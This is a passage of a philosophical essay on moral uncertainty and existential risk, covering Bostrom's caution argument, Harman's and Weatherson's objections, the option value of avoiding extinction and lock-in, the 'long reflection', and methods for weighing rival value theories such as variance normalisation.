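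MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give an everyday example with the same structure. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but is not sure. If it does have value, the risotto is the better choice, and if it does not, she loses nothing by ordering it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it very clear that ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate in some sense, whether or not it is wrong.

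The cautious option no longer dominates once choosing it means giving up something else of value. If saving the moss would use money that could pay for a child's operation, saving it is worse on the view that biodiversity has no final value. We would then have to decide how much weight to give each view, which is presumably why Bostrom says only that we "perhaps" have reason to act. The blog post's argument about meat includes a similar condition, that killing the animal has no comparably great moral benefit to offset the risk.

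Extinction does not meet Bostrom's condition even if preventing it requires no sacrifice. It would be an enormous loss according to total utilitarianism, but an improvement according to negative utilitarians and Benatar. Anyone who gives these last two views any credence cannot rule out that extinction would be good, so survival does not dominate. She may still have very strong reasons to prevent extinction, but those reasons depend on how confident she is in each view and how much is at stake if it is true.

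Bostrom's conclusion extends beyond the biodiversity case. It applies to any outcome that we reasonably judge might be existentially bad, even if it might also be good. That is reasonable if he is only saying what counts as a risk, since a cave can be risky even if it might contain treasure. But to decide whether we should avoid the outcome, we also need to consider the chance that it would be good.

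The genie case shows the difference. Suppose we have a 20% credence that the future we want to wish for is dismally flawed, and that without the genie there is a 30% chance of some other existential catastrophe. If all these catastrophes would be equally bad and all the alternatives equally good, we should make the wish, even though it carries a serious existential risk. (We might do better still to ask the genie to wait while we think.)

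### Comparing a doubtful catastrophe with a certain one

If moral doubt is a source of risk, it can change which risks look largest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation settles permanently into some unfamiliar way of life. We have a 30% credence that this would be an existential catastrophe, and a 70% credence that it would be neither better nor worse than what would have happened instead. The chance of an existential catastrophe from this source is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which is higher than the risk from a second event that has a 2% probability but that everybody is certain would be an existential catastrophe.

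If the two catastrophes would involve equally large losses, the first risk is 1.5 times as large as the second. Someone who counted only the outcomes that everyone agrees are catastrophic would put the first risk at zero, while someone who ignored moral doubt and treated the first event as certainly bad would put it at 10%. The next table shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. Each figure is the probability at which an event that was certain to be a full-sized catastrophe if it happened would be equally serious.

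| Assumptions about the first event | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|
| 30% credence that it is existentially bad, otherwise neutral | 3% |
| 20% credence that it is existentially bad, otherwise neutral | 2% |
| 30% credence that it is existentially bad, but the loss would be half as large | 1.5% |
| 30% credence that it is existentially bad, and 10% that it would be equally good | 2% |

These calculations treat a credence in a moral claim exactly like a credence in a factual one, as Bostrom's second premise suggests, but this method is not settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself.

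It is also unclear how to arrive at a figure like 30%. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should not be too sure of our moral views, because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the psychological studies they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. Nobody can check moral opinions against known answers, so these studies do not measure how wrong people are about ethics, but they do make it hard to defend a credence of one in a million that a proposed future is morally flawed.

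Bostrom makes a related point about scientific estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The possible mistake adds about ten in a million to the risk, so most of the danger comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Similarly, even if a philosophical argument that some strange future would be perfectly acceptable is convincing, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

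### The objection that moral doubt is irrelevant

Some philosophers reject Bostrom's second premise. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's doubts about morality usually make no difference to what she ought to do. Harman begins with an example about blame, in which Anne gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. In one sense she should not have done so, but given what she believed, she acted as she should, and we do not blame her.

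In another example, Max works for a Mafia family and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's financial interests. If what we ought to do, given our beliefs, depends on our moral beliefs as well as our factual ones, then Max ought to kill and would be as blameless as Anne. Harman thinks he is plainly blameworthy, because he knows that he is killing innocent people. She concludes that what we ought to do depends on our beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is actually true. On her view, our credences in moral views matter only when they are evidence about the facts.

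Harman applies this to people who are merely unsure. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, an argument from moral risk implies that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he should obviously keep it. In another case, a slaveholder is 90% sure that he is morally required to beat his slaves. Everyone agrees that he should not. Harman's explanation is that he knows what he is doing to them and it is wrong, so she doesn't need to appeal to moral caution.

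If Harman is right, Bostrom's inference fails in the biodiversity case, because whether we have a reason to save the moss depends on whether biodiversity actually has final value, not on how confident we are that it does. Moral doubt could still matter indirectly. Harman describes a woman who does not know what a red button does, and whose morally sensible adviser says there is a 10% chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. She should leave it alone, because the adviser presumably thinks that the button might kill somebody. Similarly, if wise people hesitated over a future that we were about to choose, they might have noticed a fact about it that we had missed.

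In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) attacks the analogy between factual and moral doubt. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that a bottle contains syrup and not arsenic. Martha has studied the ethics of eating meat and is fairly sure, but not certain, that ordering a steak is morally permissible. Weatherson thinks it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak if she is right about meat. Claire Field describes the dispute as one about recklessness, since Harman and Weatherson accept that people can be reckless about facts but deny that moral doubt makes a choice reckless in the same way.

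Weatherson thinks Martha is more like a man who gets nothing out of paintings and walks past an art gallery on his way home. The man gives some credence to the theory that appreciating beauty is part of living well, but the theory is false. Going in would be almost no trouble, yet it seems perfectly rational not to bother. His only reason to go in would be a desire to live well, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this an odd thing to want for its own sake. A sensible person wants health, happiness and friends, and similarly, a good person cares about honesty and other people's welfare. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling it a kind of fetishism to care about doing the right thing as such.

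He also finds a puzzle in the simplest principle of moral caution, under which it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha accepts this principle, is 95% sure that eating steak is permissible, and is certain that eating tofu is. The principle implies that eating steak is wrong, because it might be wrong and she could eat tofu instead. So she should be certain that eating steak is wrong, which contradicts her being 95% sure that it isn't.

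### Replies to the objection

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that "ought" has more than one sense. In their example, Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is certain that she should maximise total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare.

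| Susan's choice | Value if only human welfare counts | Value if both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 |
| Give everything to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the dose is not the best choice on either view, so in one sense Susan can be sure that she ought not to do it. Yet doing anything else seems reckless. When she decides that she ought to split the dose, she does not conclude that both views are false, so she must be using "ought" in a second sense that takes account of her doubt. This distinction also offers a way out of Weatherson's puzzle. Martha can be sure that she ought, in the second sense, to avoid steak and still be 95% sure that eating it is permissible in the first. Weatherson considers a version of this reply on which Martha would be irrational but not immoral, and thinks that it still gives the wrong verdict.

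In a variation, Susan can pay $5 for a letter in which her future self, after long reflection, explains what she concluded about chimpanzees. It seems clear that she should buy it. But on either view, the best act is to give the drug to the right patient at once and keep the $5. Anyone who thinks Susan should do whatever is actually right therefore cannot explain why she should find out more first. This is a serious problem for Harman and Weatherson, at least when there is time to think.

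The charge of fetishism is less troubling. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that a good person can care both about other people's welfare and about whether she is acting rightly. If she cared only about what she already valued, it is hard to see why learning she had been wrong would lead her to value anything new. Someone who wants to protect future people from our moral mistakes also seems to care about those people, not just about her own conscience.

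Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman in particular. He thinks that under uncertainty we ought to do whatever counts as our best try at doing what we have reason to do. Someone who does not know which moral view is true cannot follow the instruction to act on the true one, just as a doctor who does not know which drug will work cannot follow the instruction to give that drug. Such a person needs a standard she can use while in doubt.

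Sepielli also denies that the relevant probabilities are just the agent's own degrees of belief. Bob may have a 10% credence that women should not drive, but Sepielli puts the probability of that claim at about zero, so the claim gives Bob no reason to break his promise. Bostrom can reply similarly, because he refers to what we "reasonably judge" and defines probability by the credence of an ideally reasonable observer. Harman anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that if people can be justified in believing what others tell them, someone like Max might be justified in his moral certainty and would still be to blame for killing.

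That answer matters less if we separate blame from guidance, as Sepielli does. We can condemn Max and still want to know how a government that is unsure about the value of biodiversity should set its budget. Bostrom's argument is about what society should try to prevent, and it does not require that anybody who follows it be blameless. Harman's argument is therefore weaker against Bostrom than against a theory of moral responsibility.

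Weatherson responds to the demand for guidance by arguing that the doubt can go on without end. Someone unsure what is right may also be unsure how to act on that doubt. She might choose the option most likely to be permissible, or the one with the highest expected moral value, and she would need a further rule to decide between those methods. Eventually some standard has to apply to her whether or not she accepts it, and Weatherson would prefer that standard to concern what is actually valuable.

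Sepielli answers that the different levels of doubt may converge. Suppose the first method gives option A a score of 10 and option B a score of −10, the second method gives the reverse, and we have 80% credence in the second. If we follow the more probable method, we choose B. If we weigh the methods by their probabilities, B scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and A scores −6, so we choose B again. Sepielli admits that convergence is less likely when there are more options and more theories.

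Even if these replies succeed, arguments for moral caution require a safe option, and Weatherson notes that public policy rarely offers one. A legislator who bans meat may avoid one moral risk, but she takes another by restricting people's freedom. Many ways to prevent existential catastrophe also replace one risk with another. Bostrom warns that, without adequate safeguards, a system strong enough to monitor the whole world for dangerous technology would itself create a very significant existential risk, that of a permanent repressive regime.

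### What the doubt is about

Bostrom's argument also raises a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anybody thinks. On this view, doubt about biodiversity is like doubt about an unproved theorem. There is a right answer, and everybody could be wrong about it. The genie's offer is then dangerous because all of humanity could agree on a future and be mistaken about its value. Like a 30% credence in the theorem, a 30% credence that the future is flawed expresses uncertainty about a fixed answer, not how often such futures are flawed.

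Moral realism seems to fit Bostrom's second premise best. If moral facts are like other facts, it is hard to see why doubts about them should not affect what we do. Weatherson acknowledges this difficulty. He says his position is consistent with views on which people can talk of moral "facts" without meaning quite what a realist means. He would like to reconcile it with thoroughgoing moral realism, but he is not sure this is possible.

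Suppose instead that there are no moral facts and nothing is really good or bad. Then no wish could be a moral mistake. But someone who thinks this merely possible can keep most of Bostrom's argument, because if nothing matters, no option is better than any other, so that possibility gives her no reason to choose differently. In the earlier example, a 50% credence that nothing matters would halve both risks, the doubtful one from 3% to 1.5% and the certain one from 2% to 1%, so the doubtful risk would still be larger.

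There may also be moral truths that depend on us. On one such view, what is good for someone to aim at depends on what she would value if she were fully informed and had reflected for long enough. She can be wrong about what that is. People often want something for years and then, once they understand it better, cannot see why they wanted it. On this view, the danger in the genie's offer would be that humanity might irreversibly choose something it would have rejected after more reflection. Doubt about value would then be partly doubt about psychology, which would make it harder for Harman to separate moral doubt from doubt about the facts.

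Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are attitudes such as approval and disapproval, not beliefs. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty is a significant problem for this view. I can be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong. I can also be very unsure whether eating meat is wrong, but convinced that it is terrible if it is. If these judgements are just forms of disapproval, it is not obvious how disapproval could reflect both how bad I think something is and how sure I am. A non-cognitivist might say that my uncertainty is a worry that my attitudes would change if I were better informed or more imaginative, which is close to being unsure what I would value on reflection.

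If moral doubt is about reflective values, however, the answer may not be the same for everyone. Two people might think for as long as they liked, make no mistakes and still end up valuing different things. One could then be right to regard the genie's future as an existential catastrophe while the other was right to welcome it.

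## Keeping options open until more is known about value

The genie's offer would be less dangerous if humanity could put off its wish until it knew more about what is worth wishing for. Bostrom thinks we should treat other irreversible choices in a similar way. We may not yet be able even to imagine the best futures open to us, so he sees great option value (the value of keeping a choice open until we know more) in preserving our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. We can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

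1. We are deeply unsure what makes a future good.
2. Later generations could know much more about this than we do.
3. Nobody can undo extinction, and nobody is at all likely to undo a lock-in, a state of civilisation that people will almost certainly never leave.
4. If humanity survives and stays free to change course, later generations can act on what they learn.
5. So we have strong reason to prevent extinction and lock-in now, before we know which future would be best.

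Suppose you inherit a box of letters in a language you can't read. You could burn them to free a shelf, but you could never get them back if they turned out to matter. Keeping them makes sense, but only if you might one day learn the language or find a translator.

Unlike the usual arguments against extinction, this one does not assume that the future will be good. A total utilitarian and a follower of Benatar who each have some doubts about their own view could both want wiser descendants to settle the question.

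### Bostrom's four conditions

Later generations would need more than survival to choose well. Bostrom thinks they would need far greater insight (intelligence, knowledge and judgement), a far greater ability to coordinate globally, and far more technology and resources. Their values must also not become corrupted along the way. Coordination, technology and resources give humanity more options, insight allows it to predict where each option leads, and uncorrupted values make it want to choose well. A civilisation that met the first three conditions but had come to enjoy cruelty would use its powers to make the future worse.

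The condition about values is the hardest to apply, because someone who is unsure which values are right may be unable to tell corruption from improvement. Many devout people in the seventeenth century would have seen religious toleration as moral decay. Perhaps we can instead judge how values changed, and trust a change that came from argument and experience more than one from propaganda.

The order in which humanity meets the conditions also matters. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, causes enormous harm and allows no effective defence. The atomic bomb might have been one if it had not needed fissile material, which is rare and expensive to produce. A civilisation that keeps drawing before it has learned to coordinate may eventually draw one.

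Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a safe path to technological maturity rather than stay as it is until it is wiser, because its present state is temporary. He compares it to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in mid-air it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Cutting the engines back until it hovers would only delay the crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

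The analogy is imperfect because a rocket's crew know where they want to go. Bostrom answers that insight, coordination and capability would help with almost any aim, perhaps even that of ending humanity's existence. In a note, he says that humanity should ideally also acquire the means to do this, in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful collective deliberation showed it to be best. He adds that having such means might be good only if people had first become wise enough not to use them by mistake.

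### What moral information is worth

Learning more about value takes time and money that people could spend on other things. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a way to decide how much to spend. They use "moral information" to mean any argument, intuition, experience or other thing that ought to change your credences in fundamental moral claims. Its expected value is the expected value of the decision you would make with it, minus that of the decision you would make without it.

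In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Spending $100 on preventing malaria provides one year of healthy human life. Spending $100 on campaigns against battery cages lets 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year. She has a 99% credence that the improvement in the hens' lives has no value, and a 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen.

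The malaria grant is therefore worth 100,000 healthy years and the hen grant 38,000 in expectation, so she should fund malaria prevention. If she could first learn the truth about hens, there is a 1% chance that she would switch to a grant worth 3.8 million healthy years, a gain of 3.7 million. The information is worth 1% of that gain, or 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. If she had to pay for the information out of her $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to about $2.7 million.

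In another example, a student could become a lawyer and help 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that helping her family matters a hundred times as much, and 5% confident that everyone matters equally. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate that she should be willing to spend over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that would give her the right answer.

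These invented figures are so high partly because they assume perfect information, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that moral information is almost always imperfect. If the research had only a one in ten chance of settling the foundation's question about hens, and would otherwise teach the foundation nothing, it would be worth $370,000. Somebody who would do the same thing whatever she learned would gain nothing from information, apart from benefits such as peace of mind. But the value of information rises in proportion to the stakes, so it could be worth a great deal to people deciding the whole future, if they can still act on it.

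### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity set aside an era for finding out what is valuable. Ord's strategy, as quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes a "long reflection", and only afterwards works to achieve its potential.

MacAskill described the second phase in two interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects with other early discussions. MacAskill notes that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, and infers that we probably make mistakes just as bad. He therefore suggests that perhaps ten billion people could spend 10,000 years debating what matters before anyone leaves for other stars. In the first interview, 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will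 probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he says that 10,000 years is "absolutely nothing" for a civilisation that may last billions of years. Even if it lasts only one billion, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

During the reflection, people would lock in as little as possible and avoid committing to any one method of moral reasoning. They would pursue things that seem good on almost any view, such as empathy, cooperation and a better understanding of the world. If they still disagreed at the end, they might compromise by devoting some parts of the universe to art and flourishing and others to pure bliss. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer the systems to supply arguments and new experiences while people make the judgements, at least at first.

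The plan partly answers Arepo's complaint that talk of humanity's potential assumes we ought to fill the universe with people. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* points out that supporters of the long reflection propose to hold off on using technology to transform human nature (transhumanist enhancement) until people have decided what humanity's potential is for.

Ord has good reason to put security first, because even a small annual risk is very likely to cause a catastrophe eventually if it never falls. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of debate. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk would have to be about one in a million a year, or one in 100 million if the debate lasted a million years.

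Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years, and finds the idea spectacularly bad. Enforcement is an obvious difficulty, because a single group that launched self-replicating probes could end the reflection for everybody. Everyone would have to hold back for far longer than any state has lasted. A body strong enough to ensure that would have much of the power that Bostrom fears could lead to permanent repression, so the attempt to avoid lock-in could cause it.

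Another objection, in *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, is that restrictions on physical progress could undermine our rationality and capacity for moral progress. This is plausible because people often discover what they value by trying to live in new ways, and they have less reason to test an idea if they may never act on it. MacAskill could reply that he wants people to have new experiences and better technology, and would rule out only changes they could not reverse. But someone would have to decide which changes are reversible, and that can be hard to predict. For example, a new form of family life might start as an experiment but be impossible to give up three generations later.

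A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* thinks the dispute is about values, because Hanson does not particularly want present human values to shape the distant future. Someone who shares that attitude has little to gain from a long period of reflection on human values. People who do want to steer the future still face the enforcement problem, which supporters of the long reflection have not yet worked out how to solve.

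### Whether anyone would use the option

MacAskill once wrote that if humanity continues to exist, it will always have the option of letting itself go extinct later. In the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) argues that this option has little value, an argument that also appears separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. The option is valuable only if humanity would be able and willing to change course if it later learned that its prospects were bad. Rozendal points out that people wise, altruistic and well coordinated enough to do this would probably not be facing a bad future in the first place; the futures most worth fearing are those in which humanity is powerful but foolish or divided.

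An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance that the future will be worth 100 and a 40% chance that it will be worth −300, and that extinction is worth 0. If nobody could ever change course, survival would have an expected value of 60 − 120 = −60, so extinction would be better. Now let *r* be the probability that people in a bad future recognise that it is bad and end it before it has done much harm, so that its value is 0. The expected value of survival is then

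60 − 120 × (1 − *r*)

which is positive only if *r* is greater than 50%.

To use the option, people have to discover the truth about value, care about it and be able to act on it. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier steps succeed, *r* is about 51% and survival is barely worth having. If each has a 70% chance, *r* is about 34% and survival is worth about −19.

*r* depends on how likely people in *bad* futures are to have the wisdom, concern and power to end them, and it would be easy to use the figure for all surviving futures by mistake. Suppose that people have this ability in 65% of all surviving futures. If it were equally likely in good and bad futures, *r* would be 65% and survival would be worth 18. But if people have it in 95% of good futures and only 20% of bad ones, the overall figure is still 65%, and survival is worth −36.

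Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the same objection about the option not to settle space. To refuse for moral reasons, future people would need good values, a good idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to give up the profits. They would also have to stop every group from going. People who met these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly humane way if they did go, while indifferent or malicious people would go regardless. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with four equally likely combinations of moral view and future rulers, again using invented numbers for the value of settling space.

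| Correct moral view | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things has priority | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to go |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

The option to stay at home raises the average only from −3.75 to −1.25, because good people avoid a loss of 10 and nobody avoids the loss of 100. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07 when the future's value was 90% likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9, though that figure rests on guesswork. They still think reducing extinction risk is good on most views that judge acts by their consequences, partly because other beings might settle space in our place and do it worse.

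How serious the objection is depends on what we are unsure about. If the 40% in the first example is the chance that tyrants will take over, *r* is probably low. But the 40% might be our credence in a moral view on which a peaceful and prosperous future is terrible, for instance because no amount of happiness makes up for the suffering in it. The people in that future could be thoughtful and free, and they might well discover that the view is correct. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value is larger when the doubt is mainly moral. The argument is therefore strongest for the moral uncertainty Bostrom started from, and much weaker as a reply to people who fear that the wrong rulers will take control.

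Even then, decent people may not choose as you would. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that keeping options open works best when you will be the one to choose. Humanity as a whole might endorse harsh retribution, or accept a serious risk of vast suffering to gain enormous happiness. If you would reject those choices after reflection, you can't count on humanity to do the same.

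The 50% threshold also depends on what people can do with the option. If they could repair a bad future and make it worth 100, *r* would only have to exceed 37.5%. But they might also end a good future by mistake. If the chance of that were 20% and repair were impossible, good futures would contribute 48 instead of 60, and *r* would have to exceed 60%. Rozendal mentions a related danger, that a small group might cause extinction just when the future looked excellent.

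Mistakes of this kind also matter for *Axiological Cluelessness*, which finds that strong ignorance about the future's value makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and people would end a bad future with probability *r* and a good one with probability *m*. Survival is then worth 50 × (*r* − *m*). So even with this ignorance, we have some reason to prevent extinction if later people are at all better than chance at telling good futures from bad ones. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks we also know nothing about whether they would be.

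### Extinction, lock-in and delay

Rozendal's criticism covers only extinction, while Bostrom's argument also covers lock-in. Preventing lock-in affects option value more directly, because it can raise *r*. In the first example, survival is worth −36 if *r* is 20%. Institutions that raised *r* to 60% would make it worth 12, so preventing extinction would be good instead of bad.

If the bad future were worth only −50, survival would be worth 40 even with no chance of changing course, so the case against extinction would not depend on option value. If the best possible future were worth 0, as it might be for a negative utilitarian, no value of *r* could make survival better than extinction in this simple model. The option value argument therefore matters most to people torn between these views.

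*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. One commenter suggests that reducing the risk of undesirable lock-in is good whatever the expected value of the future. The reply is that even a bad lock-in might prevent something worse. Some lock-ins are also good, and most people would welcome a permanent ban on slavery. The option-value argument gives us reason to keep choices open if wiser people might want to make them, and it is hard to think of much they could learn that would make them want slavery back.

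The argument favours delay when acting is irreversible, waiting is not, and people are likely to learn something useful in the meantime. Suppose humanity has to choose a permanent plan for settling space. The right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. People have a 60% chance of choosing correctly now and would have a 90% chance after 10,000 years of thought. Acting now has an expected value of 60. If the risk of extinction during the wait is one in 100,000 a year and disappears once they choose, waiting has an expected value of about 81. At one in 10,000 a year, that falls to about 33. The two options are about equal at one in 25,000 a year.

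This leaves out whatever people lose by starting late. Bostrom thinks that loss is small, because most of the value lies in how well humanity uses its resources over billions of years. On that scale, he calls even several million years "brief". Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would disagree, since those people will all be dead before the reflection is over.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in ten years, a government that keeps putting off the decision about whether survival is good has in effect chosen extinction. Lukas Gloor, whose criticism of the option-value argument MichaelA quotes, applies similar reasoning to suffering risks. He thinks most expected suffering comes from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return, so people can plausibly do more about the most pressing of these risks now than after a long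 reflection. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants might discover facts that change which risks matter. But he denies that it can make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives little credence to views on which a very good future would be a great gain.

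## How to weigh rival theories when ranking risks

A foundation with a budget to spend this year can't wait for a long reflection to end. It has to choose between preventing extinction, permanent tyranny and vast suffering, and its staff may be unsure which theory of value is correct. Harman and Weatherson deny that this doubt should affect the choice. If the staff think it should, they need a rule that turns the theories, and their credence in each, into one ranking of the risks.

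### Expected value across theories

The best-known rule treats doubt about theories like doubt about the weather. For each option, you multiply the value that each theory gives it by your credence in that theory, and add up the results. If *C*(*T*) is your credence in theory *T*, and *V*(*o*) with the same subscript is the value of option *o* on that theory, then

EV(*o*) = *C*(*T*₁) × *V*₁(*o*) + *C*(*T*₂) × *V*₂(*o*) + … + *C*(*T*ₙ) × *V*ₙ(*o*)

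On one view, you should choose the option with the highest total. Mogensen thinks this is arguably the dominant view among philosophers who believe normative uncertainty affects what we ought to do.

*Moral Uncertainty* defends the rule by comparing ethics with mathematics. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but if you haven't worked it out, you could sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is 7. Moral truths, if there are any, are also necessary, but that does not stop us from weighing moral claims by probability. People may also not know which kind of doubt they have. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat persons might be unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether she is unsure about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken.

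The rule needs values with meaningful sizes. Some theories only rank options, like a list of finishing positions in a race without the times, and multiplying a rank by a credence gives no meaningful result. The rule also needs intertheoretic comparisons, which are judgments about whether a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show why comparisons between theories matter. One population has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, for a total of 200. Another has 16 people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. Suppose you are equally confident in the average and total views. Moving to the larger population seems to have an expected value of ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5, so it looks better. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units. We could just as well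 write its values as 50 million and 25 million, and then the smaller population has a much higher expected value.

When theories do share a scale, someone who follows the rule acts much like someone certain of a mixture of them. Suppose your credence is *p* in total utilitarianism and 1 − *p* in a critical-level view with level *c*. Mogensen notes that you should then act roughly as if the critical level were (1 − *p*)*c*. With 60% credence in the total view and 40% in a view with a critical level of 10, a new life at welfare *w* is worth 0.6 × *w* + 0.4 × (*w* − 10) = *w* − 4, so you act as if the critical level were 4. You would therefore count a future full of people at welfare 3 as a loss, even though it would be good on the theory you think most likely.

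Other moral doubts also make the future look worse. Mogensen knows of no plausible view on which inequality is good in itself, so any credence in egalitarianism makes inequality count against a future, with no opposing view to offset it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue similarly that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness on some reasonable views, equally on others, and less on none. Someone fairly confident that the two matter equally should therefore still give suffering some extra weight.

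Average utilitarianism might have the opposite effect. If wild animals have kept average welfare below zero until now, the average view counts adding some slightly bad lives as an improvement, as a critical-level view with a negative level would. Your credence in the average view could then offset some of the effect of your credence in a positive critical level. Whether it does depends on how we compare the two theories.

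### Finding a common scale

The most natural way to compare two theories is to find something they agree about. Consider the total view and a person-affecting view on which only existing people matter. They seem to agree about how good it is to make a living person healthier, and to disagree only about whether future people also count. We can therefore give a unit of welfare for a living person the same value on both views. An action that gives ten future people one unit each is then worth ten units on the total view and nothing on the person-affecting view.

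Using a case on which two theories agree to set a common unit does not always work, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving one as the unit. But the exchange rate between the theories then depends on the women's age. Suppose prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so the rate is 9 to 1. If they are 64, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so the rate is about 16.5 to 1. We therefore cannot tell from their agreement whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism with more concern for the badly off or with less concern for the well off.

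Another answer is that each theory already has an absolute scale. There are then many versions of the average view, which share every ranking and ratio but differ in how much everything matters. Your doubts about the exchange rate are doubts about which version is true. This makes comparisons meaningful, but it doesn't settle how much credence to give each version, and the higher rates have the most influence on the result. If you think it equally likely that a point of average welfare is worth 10 or 1,000 units of total welfare, you should act as if it were worth 505. Some philosophers accept that the choice is partly personal and that many exchange rates are reasonable, just as many starting credences may be.

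If there is no fact about how two theories compare, we can still look for a fair way to combine them. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which gives each theory's best available option the same score, and does the same for each theory's worst. This favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. If she matches the two ranges over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She then ought not to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

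MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance normalisation. For each theory, you subtract the average value of the options from each option's value, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values are spread. You then weight the new scores by your credences as before. They argue that this gives each theory "equal say", because a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, and variance normalisation puts every other theory at the same distance from that one. They don't claim that the same amount is really at stake on each theory. Nobody can be unfair to a theory, and if utilitarians think a choice is unimportant, we should normally represent it as unimportant for utilitarianism, so the method is a fallback for theories that cannot be compared.

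### When large populations decide the matter

Greaves and Ord argue that for choices about very large populations, the details of how we compare the theories hardly matter. Suppose the *n* people who have lived so far have an average welfare of 5, and we can add one person with a welfare of 4. This raises total welfare by 4 whatever the size of *n*, but lowers average welfare by 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as *n* grows.

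Now give the total view only 1% credence and the average view 99%, and let one point of average welfare be worth *s* units of total welfare. Adding the person has an expected value of

0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × *s* / (*n* + 1)

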